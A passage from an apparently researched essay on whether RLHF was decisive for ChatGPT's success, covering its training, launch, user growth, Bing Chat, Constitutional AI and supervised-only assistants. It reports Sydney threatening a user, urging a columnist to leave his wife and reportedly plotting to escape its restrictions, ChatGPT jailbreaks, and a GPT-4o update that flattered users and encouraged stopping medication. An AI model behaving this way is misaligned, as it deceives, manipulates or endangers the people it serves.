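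The delay could have been longer if OpenAI's early team and everyone close to it had not worked on RLHF. In September 2019, Böhm and colleagues were at roughly the same stage as OpenAI, which then took 30 months to publish the InstructGPT paper. A well-funded group that took up their approach in June 2020, after seeing GPT-3, and worked at OpenAI's pace would have produced its equivalent of InstructGPT in December 2022, nine months late. If nobody had started until January 2022, when Google published LaMDA, the equivalent would have arrived in July 2024, 28 months late.

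ChatGPT came out eight months after the InstructGPT paper, and OpenAI may not have needed all of that time. If it needed none of it, the nine-month delay would have held up an RLHF version of ChatGPT by only about a month, and the 28-month delay by 20 months. The true figures are probably closer to nine and 28 months, because OpenAI used at least part of the time to collect and rank dialogues.

A late starter would probably have gone faster than OpenAI did, because RLHF became easier as models improved. The 2017 prototype failed, and the GPT-2 version mostly copied text from its input. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF made small models worse at many standard tests but improved their 13- and 52-billion-parameter models when the prompt contained no sample questions. Anyone who tried it on a model the size of GPT-3 would have seen encouraging results early. Labelling wasn't a great obstacle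 either, since at one stage roughly 20 crowdworkers had supplied about 80% of Anthropic's data.

The evidence is therefore consistent with a delay of between zero and a little over two years. A delay of less than a year seems most likely, mainly because OpenAI itself had the people, the customers and the need. A delay near the upper end would require a large group of researchers to avoid RLHF and every company with a strong language model to settle for supervised training, as Google and Meta did in 2022.

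## ChatGPT: what OpenAI changed and how the public took it up

By the autumn of 2022, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each had a chatbot trained with RLHF, but only OpenAI released one to the public. It made ChatGPT available for free on the web on 30 November, and a million people signed up in five days. ChatGPT's success surprised its developers, who have since given different accounts of which new features were responsible.

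### How OpenAI trained it

OpenAI's launch post describes ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, made by the same methods with slightly different data. Trainers wrote dialogues in which they played both user and assistant, and they could look at a model's suggestions as they wrote. OpenAI mixed these dialogues with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogues. To collect preference data, it had trainers chat with the model, picked one of the model's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had the trainers rank them. OpenAI therefore trained ChatGPT's reward model on replies in the middle of a conversation, whereas it had trained InstructGPT's mostly on replies to single requests.

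The supervised part of the training was not entirely human work, because trainers could adapt suggested replies. When they did, they were already doing some of the editing that Schulman thought could substitute for reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of dialogues or rankings. OpenAI had published a comparison between InstructGPT and the supervised model it started from, but it never published one for ChatGPT.

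The post does argue that supervised training makes a model bad at admitting ignorance. The ideal answer depends on what the model knows, but a labeller writes answers from their own knowledge. Suppose a labeller correctly names the first mayor of a small town. If the model never learned that name in pretraining, imitating the answer teaches it to state names confidently when it doesn't know them. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers, so labellers can rank "I don't know" above a wrong name if they spot the error. But OpenAI admitted that its reinforcement learning had "no source of truth". Training the model to be more cautious also made it decline questions it could have answered correctly.

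Schulman told Patel that a related fault took much less work to fix. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber. OpenAI added about 30 examples of the model explaining that it couldn't do such things, and the model learned to admit limitations that the examples didn't cover. Schulman didn't say which stage of training used the examples, but 30 good replies are easy to add to supervised fine-tuning.

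Human rankings also gave ChatGPT some unplanned habits. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), Jan Leike told Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review that nobody had explicitly put in the phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI". Raters ranked it highly, so the model kept using it. According to OpenAI, trainers also preferred longer answers that looked more thorough, which made ChatGPT wordy.

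### What was new for users

| | OpenAI's API before ChatGPT | ChatGPT at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Mostly single instructions | Dialogues as well |
| Earlier messages | The customer had to send them again | The web page did this automatically |
| Harmful requests | No training to refuse in InstructGPT | Frequent refusals and a separate content filter |
| Interface | A box of text for the model to continue | A chat page |
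| Price | A charge per token | Free |
| Access | A developer account and, in the early years, a waiting list | An ordinary account and no waiting list |

Reinforcement learning was also new to almost everyone, since text-davinci-003 had brought PPO to the API only two days earlier.

ChatGPT could refer back to earlier messages in the same conversation, but at first it didn't let users return to old conversations. In a podcast from OpenAI (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the team left this feature out on purpose to keep the product small, and that it was the first thing users asked for.

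Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the model had "automatically learned refusal behavior" from human preferences. This sounds less automatic in Leike's account, where he listed refusing certain tasks among the things the model had to do as an assistant, along with asking follow-up questions when a request was unclear and saying that it was an AI.

### What its makers credited

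Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on ChatGPT, told Heaven that the team had used much the same method as for InstructGPT but added some conversational data, which had "a big positive impact". Schulman said the models' raw abilities hardly differed on standard benchmarks, but ChatGPT was more accessible and usable. It was better at working out what users meant, and they could get what they wanted by going back and forth. Leike agreed that it wasn't a fundamentally more capable model. He thought people were responding to an AI that tried to be helpful, talked in dialogue and was easy to reach through a chat page, but he said "we don't understand" why it had spread so fast.

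Heaven's article calls RLHF ChatGPT's "secret sauce", but the phrase is his own, and none of the four people he interviewed singled out reinforcement learning. This is weak evidence against RLHF's importance, because they were comparing ChatGPT with InstructGPT, which in its published form also had RLHF. Fedus's "conversational data" presumably included both the dialogues that trainers wrote and the replies they ranked, so his remark doesn't separate the effects of supervised training and RLHF.

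Andrew Mayne, who used to work at OpenAI and hosted its 2025 podcast, gave the interface more of the credit. He recalled that GPT-3.5 had been out for months and that ChatGPT looked the same on tests, but OpenAI had added the interface and "made it so you didn't have to prompt as much". A web page can lay out the text as a dialogue, but a model's ability to make sense of a short, careless request comes largely from fine-tuning. Mayne therefore credits the interface with some of what training did, though much of that could have come from supervised training rather than RLHF.

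Outsiders also noticed the effects of the training. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, a December 2022 article in the newsletter The Batch, found that ChatGPT wrote with more finesse, detail and coherence than earlier models, and with something like a personality. Its example of personality was that the model apologised when it misbehaved. Schulman attributed these apologies to training on dialogue.

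### The decision to launch

Schulman told Patel that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, more than three months before it launched a chatbot based on the older GPT-3.5. His team had been working on that chatbot for most of the year. It grew out of WebGPT, OpenAI's question-answering model, because people usually have follow-up questions. Then OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 with the methods it had developed for following instructions, including reinforcement learning, and the results were so exciting that "people forgot about chat for a little while". But GPT-4 was still too unreliable to release, and Schulman called some of its answers "pretty unhinged".

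At about this time, OpenAI decided to make a consumer product. In Rachitsky's interview *Nick Turley*, Turley gives two reasons. OpenAI couldn't experiment quickly in the API because changing a model broke customers' apps, and it heard from the people using those apps only through the developers. A group of volunteers held a hackathon with GPT-4 and built, among other things, a coding tool and a bot that joined meetings. But whatever they built, testers wanted to use it for something else. After a couple of months, the volunteers decided to release an open-ended chatbot and see what people did with it.

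OpenAI's team disagreed about when to release ChatGPT. According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), some thought they should wait for GPT-4, and some wanted a more polished product after seeing other companies' bots fail; Meta had just withdrawn Galactica. The New York Times reported that others feared a competitor would launch first. Schulman and Altman wanted an early release, and Fedus and his colleague Christina Kim say that Schulman cast the deciding vote.

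A chatbot based on GPT-4 was therefore a real alternative in November 2022, which supports Christiano's guess that GPT-4 would have caught the public's attention a few months later if ChatGPT hadn't. A year after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the team had expected the "real moment of excitement" to come with GPT-4, according to Business Insider.

Few people at OpenAI thought the GPT-3.5 version was very good. "None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman told Forbes, in an interview that Willison (2025) quotes. The night before the launch, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, asked it ten hard questions. Mark Chen, who now leads OpenAI's research, recalls in the 2025 podcast that Sutskever found perhaps five of the answers acceptable, and that people were still deciding whether to go ahead.

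Schulman remembered that the friends and family who tested ChatGPT liked it but didn't rave about it. Fedus told Heaven that the private test had given the team confidence that people might really enjoy it. Both could be right, because a few testers used it much more than the rest. According to The Verge, the group had about 50 people, and Fedus recalled that about 10% of them, or roughly five, used it every day. Two of the testers, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. Most new products would be lucky to have two such users among their first 50, but the team realized this only afterwards.

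Turley remembers ten days of work after OpenAI decided to launch, and The Verge describes a two-week sprint over Thanksgiving. Kim says much of the system already existed, so the team spent a lot of the time trying to get the model to produce bad responses. OpenAI planned to call the product "Chat with GPT-3.5" until about the day before launch.

### How many people used it?

In an internal poll, most OpenAI employees guessed that ChatGPT would get between 10,000 and 50,000 users, and when someone suggested a million, others called that wildly optimistic. The Atlantic, quoted in Willison (2023), describes a betting pool in which the highest guess for the first week was 100,000 users. Users in Japan crashed the servers within hours of the launch. Turley at first thought the dashboard was broken, and on the third day he still expected the craze to die off. Within five days of the launch, Brockman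 announced on Twitter that ChatGPT had reached a million users. That figure was OpenAI's own count of sign-ups, and some of those people may have tried ChatGPT only once.

The investment bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million users by January 2023. People usually cite this estimate when they call ChatGPT the fastest-growing internet service ever, a claim that MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* attributes only to "some estimates". A New York Times article from about the same time, which Khaleej Times reprinted as *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, gives a much lower figure. It cites two people with knowledge of OpenAI's numbers, who said that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and roughly 5 million visits a day.

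These figures are hard to reconcile. Five million visits a day is about 155 million a month, or one and a half visits each for 100 million users and about five each for 30 million. If there were 100 million users, most of them looked once and left, which doesn't fit Turley's memory of users coming back. UBS was working from outside the company, and its estimate might include people who opened the page but never got in, since ChatGPT was often at capacity. The insiders' figure of 30 million is probably closer to the number of real users. Even that was much faster growth than Instagram's, which took nearly a year to reach 10 million, while ChatGPT had been out for two months.

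ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users by December 2024, according to The Verge, and 700 million by August 2025, according to Turley. In November 2025 OpenAI reported about 800 million. By June 2026, more than a billion people were using it each month, but this figure isn't directly comparable with the weekly ones because it includes people who don't use ChatGPT every week.

### Which changes mattered?

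The chat page was the easiest part to make. Turley told Rachitsky that chat was the quickest thing to ship and that he was baffled by how well it did. A few volunteers built the product in days, including someone from the supercomputing team who had once built an iPhone app, whereas the model had taken most of a year and drew on several years of research. Most people would never have used ChatGPT without a page like this, but anyone with a good enough model could have added one almost immediately, so its absence would not have delayed the boom for long once somebody thought of it. A chat page did not guarantee success either. BlenderBot 3 had one, and The Verge reports that a chatbot OpenAI showed at Microsoft's Build conference earlier in 2022 drew almost no attention.

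ChatGPT probably spread so quickly in large part because it was free and had no waiting list. Schulman told Heaven that screenshots of ChatGPT filled his Twitter feed in the days after the launch, and anyone who saw one could try the chatbot within minutes if the servers were up. Rachitsky's notes in *Inside ChatGPT* include the lack of a waiting list among the "accidental decisions that changed history". Turley told BG2Pod that ChatGPT was free because OpenAI meant it as a demo and planned to wind it down after a month. OpenAI would presumably have given away a slightly worse chatbot for the same reason, so free access didn't depend on RLHF.

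A chatbot can become popular through screenshots that overstate its quality, because people post its cleverest or funniest replies and leave out the dull ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ChatGPT wrote something worth posting in two attempts out of five, and a supervised version would have done so in one out of five. Users of the supervised version could still have filled Twitter with impressive screenshots, but the people who tried it after seeing them would have been disappointed more often, and fewer would have come back. RLHF may therefore have mattered less for the first million sign-ups than for keeping users afterwards.

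The stronger base model helped ChatGPT do a wider range of things. Schulman's team quickly noticed that the GPT-3.5 version was good at helping with code, which was one reason they were excited about it. Pretraining probably also contributed a lot to ChatGPT's early popularity in Japan. Schulman told Patel that a model fine-tuned only on English data will usually also behave well in other languages. The model has already learned those languages in pretraining, so fine-tuning only has to teach it to be helpful.

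The testimony is strongest for training on dialogue, because Fedus and Schulman had worked with models trained with and without it. But dialogue training didn't depend on reinforcement learning.

RLHF may also have mattered by making OpenAI willing to launch ChatGPT. Schulman told Heaven that the team worried most about made-up facts, and that they were ready to release ChatGPT as long as it was better than InstructGPT and other available models on factuality and safety. Their limited tests suggested that it was a bit better. A chatbot with only supervised training might have failed that comparison. But if RLHF had never existed, the earlier models wouldn't have had it either, and the standard would have been lower. ChatGPT gave acceptable answers to five of Sutskever's ten questions. If that result left people unsure about launching, three acceptable answers might have stopped them. But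 OpenAI launched it anyway, so it can't have been very strict about quality.

No one launched the same chat page with a model that had only supervised training. OpenAI could have, because it had trained such a model as the starting point for PPO. Giving that model to a random tenth of users would have shown how much RLHF affected the number who came back. The experiment would still have missed part of RLHF's effect, since both groups would have arrived after seeing the same screenshots, most of them from the RLHF model. To find out whether a supervised chatbot could have become famous by itself, OpenAI would have had to launch it before the RLHF model.

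## Bing Chat and the need for harmlessness training

A model with only supervised training might have answered questions nearly as well as ChatGPT and still failed as a product. The argument is that a company can offer a chatbot to everyone only if it rarely says appalling things, and that RLHF made ChatGPT safe enough to leave online.

People who make this argument often start with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016. Users got it to post racist and pro-Nazi messages, in some cases by telling it to repeat them, and Microsoft took it down within a day. Tay was much cruder than ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about training methods, but large companies learned from it that an abusive chatbot could damage their reputations. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, which also behaved badly in public, but Microsoft left it running.

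RLHF doesn't automatically make a model harmless. When OpenAI asked for offensive text, InstructGPT's output was more toxic than the supervised model's. The argument therefore depends on harmlessness training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests and avoid abuse. Developers can do this training with or without reinforcement learning.

### Sydney

Microsoft opened a preview of its new Bing search engine, with a built-in chatbot, ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. At the launch, Microsoft described the underlying OpenAI model as "more powerful than ChatGPT". For each message, Bing's software ran web searches and gave the model the results, the recent conversation and a set of standing instructions called a metaprompt. The chatbot often called itself Sydney, which was Microsoft's codename for it.

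Bing Chat soon became hostile or bizarre in conversations with some users. After Marvin von Hagen, a student, posted what appeared to be its secret instructions on Twitter, the chatbot found out and wrote to him, "My rules are more important than not harming you", one of the examples that thezvi collected in *AI #1*. It also tried to persuade Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, to leave his wife for it. The conversation disturbed him so much that he couldn't sleep afterwards, according to GeekWire. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* describes it arguing with users and plotting to escape its restrictions. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gathered many of these conversations in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* and thought they were definitely worse than anything he had seen users trick ChatGPT into writing.

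A week after the launch, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* attributed the problems to sessions of 15 or more questions. Long conversations could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and it sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft said the copying took "a lot of prompting" and that most people wouldn't see it. Mikhail Parakhin, who led the Bing team, added on Twitter that the model could lose track of who had said what and start predicting the user's next message.

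After ten turns of quarrelling, more quarrelling is a probable continuation, and each hostile reply makes the next more likely because it becomes part of the text. Suppose, with an invented number, that a conversation has a 2% chance of going wrong at each turn and never recovers. The chance that it has gone wrong by turn n is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 10% after five turns, 26% after 15 and 64% after 50.

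Microsoft first responded by stopping conversations before they got that far. It announced in another *The new Bing & Edge* post that it was limiting users to five turns per session and 50 per day, and said that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Users complained, and Microsoft soon raised the limits to six and 60, as Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reports. By the end of March they were 20 and 200, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023).

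### The effect on use

The scandal didn't stop people using Bing. In the first week, users gave a thumbs up to 71% of the AI-powered answers they rated. A month after the launch, Bing had more than 100 million daily users for the first time, and about a third of the people in the chat preview used the chatbot every day (ITPro's *Bing exceeds 100m daily users in AI-driven surge*).

Users had held 45 million chats by then. In early May, Microsoft (2023) reported more than half a billion in 90 days. If both figures count the same thing, the second and third months averaged about 228 million chats each, five times as many as the first. This growth shows that the hostile replies didn't ruin the product, but not that anyone liked them, since Microsoft was letting in more people during this time.

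Bing gained little on Google, however. Between February 2023 and January 2024, its share of searches rose from 2.81% to 3.43% worldwide and from 6.35% to 7.87% in the United States, according to StatCounter figures quoted by Search Engine Land. Sydney probably doesn't explain why the gain was so small, since most people were already used to Google and the worst conversations were almost a year old by January 2024.

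Some users wanted more of Sydney. Microsoft noticed that people were using the chatbot for "social entertainment", a use it hadn't fully envisioned. When Parakhin asked on Twitter whether to relax the limits, 94% of the 64 people who answered wanted more turns than he was offering.

### Had Sydney been through RLHF?

Bing Chat would be strong evidence for the importance of RLHF if Microsoft had launched a good model without it, but the public record doesn't settle whether it did.

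Microsoft's *Building the New Bing* says that OpenAI shared its next-generation model in the summer of 2022. In March 2023 Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running "an early version" of GPT-4 for five weeks (Fortune, 2023). *Building the New Bing* doesn't mention RLHF or any other kind of fine-tuning. Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's engineering work on responsible AI, said at the launch that the company was working with OpenAI to improve the model's behavior "through fine-tuning", which could mean supervised training, RLHF or both.

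The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to slow down. According to TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*, OpenAI was concerned that the technology hadn't been trained enough. The Journal's sources said it would take time to reduce inaccurate or bizarre responses, but they didn't say what type of training was missing.

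The writer Gwern Branwen argued in February 2023 that RLHF explained the difference between Bing Chat and ChatGPT. He thought Microsoft had received a GPT-4 model with little or no RLHF and had quickly fine-tuned it on sample dialogues. Simon Willison said this theory matched some of his own suspicions but called it speculation. Gwern later wrote that events had confirmed his theory, although Microsoft had confirmed only that the model was an early GPT-4.

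| Clue | Gwern's reading | Another possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft launched ten weeks after ChatGPT | It had no time to build its own RLHF system | OpenAI could have supplied a model that already had RLHF |
| Bird described the safety work at length without mentioning RLHF | Microsoft relied on supervised training and filters | She was describing Microsoft's work, not OpenAI's |
| The chatbot repeated itself and got worse in long conversations | Base models and supervised models do this | RLHF on short conversations might not have prevented it |
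| OpenAI said the model needed more training | The missing training was RLHF | The model had some RLHF and needed more |
| On 1 March, Parakhin said that Bing's new chat modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" | RLHF was a recent addition | Earlier models had a different version of it |

John Schulman's remark about GPT-4's "pretty unhinged" answers is another reason for doubt. OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning on that model, so a GPT-4 model could have had some RLHF and still behaved like Sydney. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which describes the model's safety testing, also distinguishes an early version, fine-tuned to follow instructions, from the launch version, which was trained further to be helpful and harmless. Microsoft may have started from something like the early version.

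Gwern was probably right that Sydney had much less harmlessness training than ChatGPT. Whether it had no RLHF at all is much less certain.

### Was supervised training to blame?

Habryka accepted Gwern's account. He wrote that if Microsoft had used only supervised training on chat transcripts, then using OpenAI's RLHF instead made the difference between an economically viable product and an unviable one. He predicted that Microsoft would have to fix Sydney with RLHF.

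Parakhin's remark about RLHFed models suggests that this prediction was at least partly right. But "unviable" is too strong, because Microsoft kept the chatbot online and controlled the worst of its behavior within days by limiting the length of conversations. The limits also made it a worse product, which Microsoft could accept because most people use a search engine for short questions. They would have hurt ChatGPT more, because its users went back and forth with it to get what they wanted.

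Another commenter replied that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly even by the standards of supervised training. Sydney often repeated itself, whereas text-davinci-002 and the early 2022 version of LaMDA did not, even though neither had been through RLHF. Habryka found this plausible but was sceptical, and offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training alone, its failures would remain substantially worse than ChatGPT's.

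The reply is convincing about the repetition but weaker about abuse, because neither LaMDA nor text-davinci-002 was used under the same conditions as Sydney. Google let few outsiders use LaMDA, and text-davinci-002's customers were mostly developers. Sydney had millions of curious users, some of them journalists, and its search results could include articles and tweets about its own bad behavior, which gave the model more text of that kind to continue. LaMDA and text-davinci-002 had also learned from human ratings, so even if they were better behaved, they show only that a company could do without reinforcement learning, not without human feedback.

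BlenderBot 3 is a better example of a public chatbot without reinforcement learning. Users rarely flagged its messages as rude, but it changed the subject at any sign of trouble, which also made it duller to talk to.

Average scores can hide the rare failures that most damage a company's reputation. If one chat in 10,000 goes appallingly wrong, the effect on a win rate based on a few thousand comparisons will be barely noticeable, but 45 million chats will include 4,500 such failures. So although text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 differed only modestly in ordinary tests, their worst behavior could still have differed greatly. One commenter guessed that RLHF did relatively little to produce good responses and more to prevent bad ones. But even if RLHF made a model ten times safer, 450 of those chats would still go appallingly wrong, easily enough for a week of bad headlines, so companies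 could use RLHF to make such headlines less frequent but couldn't rely on it to prevent them.

### Other ways to make a chatbot harmless

A developer can put filters around a model without changing the model itself. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes classifiers that check the user's message and the chatbot's response. If a classifier detects something harmful, Bing can withhold the response, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search results. As a further safeguard, the metaprompt tells the model how to behave.

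Bing had filters at launch, but they evidently missed a lot. Filters work best on harms that are visible in a single message, such as a slur or a request for help with a violent crime. A declaration of love to a married columnist, for example, contains no forbidden words. To find harm that develops over a whole conversation, Microsoft had an automated agent play the user in conversations with Bing, then had GPT-4 label the results using guidelines adapted from those of expert linguists.

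Developers can also include refusals in the supervised fine-tuning examples. If a labeller answers a request for poison with a short refusal and an offer of other help, the model learns to imitate that. A few examples may be enough, as they were for teaching ChatGPT to admit what it couldn't do. But a model trained only to imitate polite conversations learns little about recovering from bad ones, whereas reinforcement learning can penalise the model's own abusive replies.

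Anthropic tested supervised and reinforcement training separately in *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper on making a model harmless without human labels for harmfulness. The researchers replaced those labels with 16 written principles and had a language model apply them.

In the supervised stage, a model trained to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke harmful output. The researchers then ask it to criticise its answer according to one of the principles and rewrite it. If the prompt asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi, the first answer might explain how, the criticism would point out that this invades the neighbour's privacy, and the revision would advise against it. Anthropic did this four times for each of 182,831 prompts, 42,496 written by people and 140,335 by a model. It then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, along with helpful answers to 135,296 ordinary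 prompts.

In the reinforcement stage, the new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model chooses the better one according to a principle. Anthropic combined 182,831 of these automatic comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on them, and used it for reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers then compared the models in conversation. They found the supervised model less harmful than one trained by RLHF only to be helpful, but more harmful than one trained by RLHF to be both helpful and harmless. After the reinforcement stage, the constitutional model was less harmful than all three. Reinforcement learning therefore made the model a good deal less harmful than supervised training alone had.

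This supports Habryka on reinforcement learning but not on human feedback, because the harmlessness labels came from a model. The supervised stage still relied partly on RLHF, since the model that wrote and revised the answers had been trained with it. The crowdworkers also had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which put the older RLHF model at a disadvantage because it refused too often. Anthropic published the method two weeks after ChatGPT came out, so OpenAI could not have copied the published method for the launch.

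### Popular chatbots with looser limits

Several companies have attracted large audiences with chatbots that say things ChatGPT wouldn't. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on LaMDA at Google, opened Character.AI to the public in September 2022. Users talk to invented characters or imitations of famous people. The characters can be rude, flirtatious or menacing, although the company blocks pornography. Its phone app, released in May 2023, had about 1.7 million installs in its first week.

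Character.AI's looser limits had consequences later. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, killed himself. A year later the company announced it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

Replika, a companion app made by the start-up Luka, lost users' goodwill by becoming stricter. In February 2023, the same month as the Sydney conversations, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to children. Luka then blocked erotic role-play for everyone. Many users were so upset by the change in their companions that Luka restored the feature the next month for people who had joined before February.

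Elon Musk's company xAI advertised its chatbot Grok in 2023 as willing to answer "spicy" questions that other systems rejected. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public posts on X, Musk's social network. xAI deleted posts, apologised and blamed a change to the chatbot's instructions. The failure was much like Tay's, but it didn't end the product, and xAI released its next model, Grok 4, the day after the posts.

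None of these companies' chatbots is a clean test of how a chatbot would do without RLHF, because the companies haven't published full accounts of their training, and xAI does use reinforcement learning. They do show that many people will use a chatbot that sometimes says shocking things, particularly if they want companionship or entertainment. A business that wants a chatbot to answer its customers' questions has far less reason to tolerate shocking replies. Harmlessness training was therefore probably more important for selling AI to businesses than for attracting ChatGPT's first million users.

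ChatGPT itself wasn't reliably harmless. Within days of its release, users had found jailbreaks, or ways around its refusals, and were posting screenshots of racist jokes and advice on committing crimes. OpenAI blocked some jailbreaks and users found others, while ChatGPT kept growing.

ChatGPT usually failed because the user was trying to make it fail, and anyone reading a screenshot of the conversation could see that. It was harder to excuse Bing Chat for threatening a user who had asked for its opinion of him. RLHF may have helped ChatGPT mainly by making bad output unlikely unless a user tried to get it.

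Microsoft's behavior also weakens the claim that companies won't launch a chatbot without good harmlessness training. Even after the Tay affair, it launched Bing Chat despite OpenAI's warning. But by then ChatGPT had shown how much there was to gain, and Microsoft wanted to launch before Google. In 2022, Google was still unwilling to release LaMDA to everyone. Bing Chat is therefore better evidence of how much risk a company would accept once the race had begun than of whether any company would have started it with a chatbot like Sydney.

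### When feedback made ChatGPT worse

Training on human feedback can also cause behavior that forces a company to withdraw a model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users and agreed with almost anything. It praised obviously bad business ideas and encouraged people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

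OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, and OpenAI thought the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company released the update because it had done well in automatic tests and the users who tried it before the full release seemed to like it.

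## Assistants trained without RLHF

No company offered a chatbot like ChatGPT built on a purely supervised model of comparable strength, but in 2023 researchers began building such models and comparing them with OpenAI's. Meta released its LLaMA base models to researchers early that year, so a university group could make an assistant without paying for pretraining. Several groups soon claimed to have come close to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning.

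Results from assistants trained without RLHF are more relevant to 2022 if people wrote the training examples, because OpenAI could have collected much the same examples early that year. If ChatGPT generated the examples, the new model indirectly learned from ChatGPT's RLHF, and nobody could have made it before an RLHF model existed.

| Assistant | Base model | Training examples | Who wrote the answers |
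|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | LLaMA | 52,000 instructions with answers | An OpenAI model |
| Vicuna | LLaMA | Conversations that users had shared online | ChatGPT |
| LIMA | LLaMA (65 billion parameters) | 1,000 prompts with answers | Forum users, wikiHow contributors and researchers |
| OpenAssistant | Several (12 to 40 billion parameters) | Conversations from a collection of 161,443 messages | Volunteers |

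### Copies of ChatGPT

Vicuna's developers claimed that it had 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and of Google's chatbot Bard. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims by training their own imitations of ChatGPT. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. The crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

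The copies did much worse on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31, while plain LLaMA scored 17 with 7 billion parameters and 20 with 13 billion. Training on ChatGPT's conversations lowered the LLaMA scores to 10 and 15. Training instead on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the test raised them to 22 and 27. Copying therefore worked for a narrow skill but not for ChatGPT's general knowledge.

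The crowdworkers had evidently been judging style. On questions that ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also gave one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained copy did so 81% of the time. GPT-4 rated the tone authoritative in 57% of LLaMA's answers and 98% of that copy's. One copy explained a reinforcement learning algorithm in the same format as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list and a closing summary, but got the algorithm completely wrong.

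People who compare answers quickly can mistake style for substance, which is a problem for every win rate based on such judgements, including those that favor RLHF. Some of InstructGPT's 73% win rate over its supervised version could also come from this mistake.

The copies also learned to refuse some requests, as ChatGPT does, and their output became less toxic as they trained on more of its conversations. So supervised training can teach a model this behavior if there are enough examples, but without RLHF, people would have had to write them.

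Gudibande and colleagues got steady improvements from using larger base models and almost none from adding more of ChatGPT's conversations. They concluded that if two groups have equally good base models, either can easily imitate the other's assistant. By that argument, GPT-3.5 was the hard part of ChatGPT to reproduce, though the fine-tuning was easy only for people who already had ChatGPT's answers.

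### A thousand good answers

For *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA without using any answers from OpenAI's models. They thought a language model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining, and that fine-tuning only teaches it which style to use with people. If so, a few examples should be enough. They took 400 questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 articles from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit and 50 examples from a collection of academic tasks. They wrote another 200 answers themselves, for a total of 1,000 examples.

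LIMA's training answers average about 685 tokens, while InstructGPT's demonstrations were often only a sentence long. LIMA therefore tests whether better demonstrations could have achieved some of what InstructGPT needed RLHF to achieve.

Crowdworkers compared LIMA with other assistants on 300 prompts and could call a tie. The last column is calculated from the one before it.

| Opponent | LIMA preferred or tied | Opponent preferred |
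|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 65% | 35% |
| Bard | 58% | 42% |
| Claude | 46% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 43% | 57% |

LIMA did better than text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with PPO. It also beat a version of Alpaca that Zhou and colleagues made by training the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52 times as many examples. The small set of human answers therefore worked better than the large set of model-generated ones.

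The comparison with text-davinci-003 may overstate how good LIMA was. The two were built on different base models, so nobody can tell how much of the result was due to fine-tuning. Most of the test prompts came from a group of the researchers who had been in close contact with the group that wrote some of the training examples. LIMA had also learned to write long answers, which crowdworkers often like. It did less well against Claude, which crowdworkers preferred 54% of the time, although according to Zhou and colleagues Claude had only 52 billion parameters. Anthropic had trained Claude with reinforcement learning from AI feedback, but Claude was also a commercial product, and its developers could have learned from a great many real conversations.

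Zhou and colleagues correctly describe LIMA's training method as having no "human preference modeling", but preferences still affected the data. They took highly rated questions from Stack Exchange with the top answer to each, provided it scored at least 10, and picked the creative writing from Reddit's most upvoted posts. Votes helped select 550 of the 1,000 examples. This resembles FeedME, except that forum users did the rating for free, years earlier and for their own reasons.

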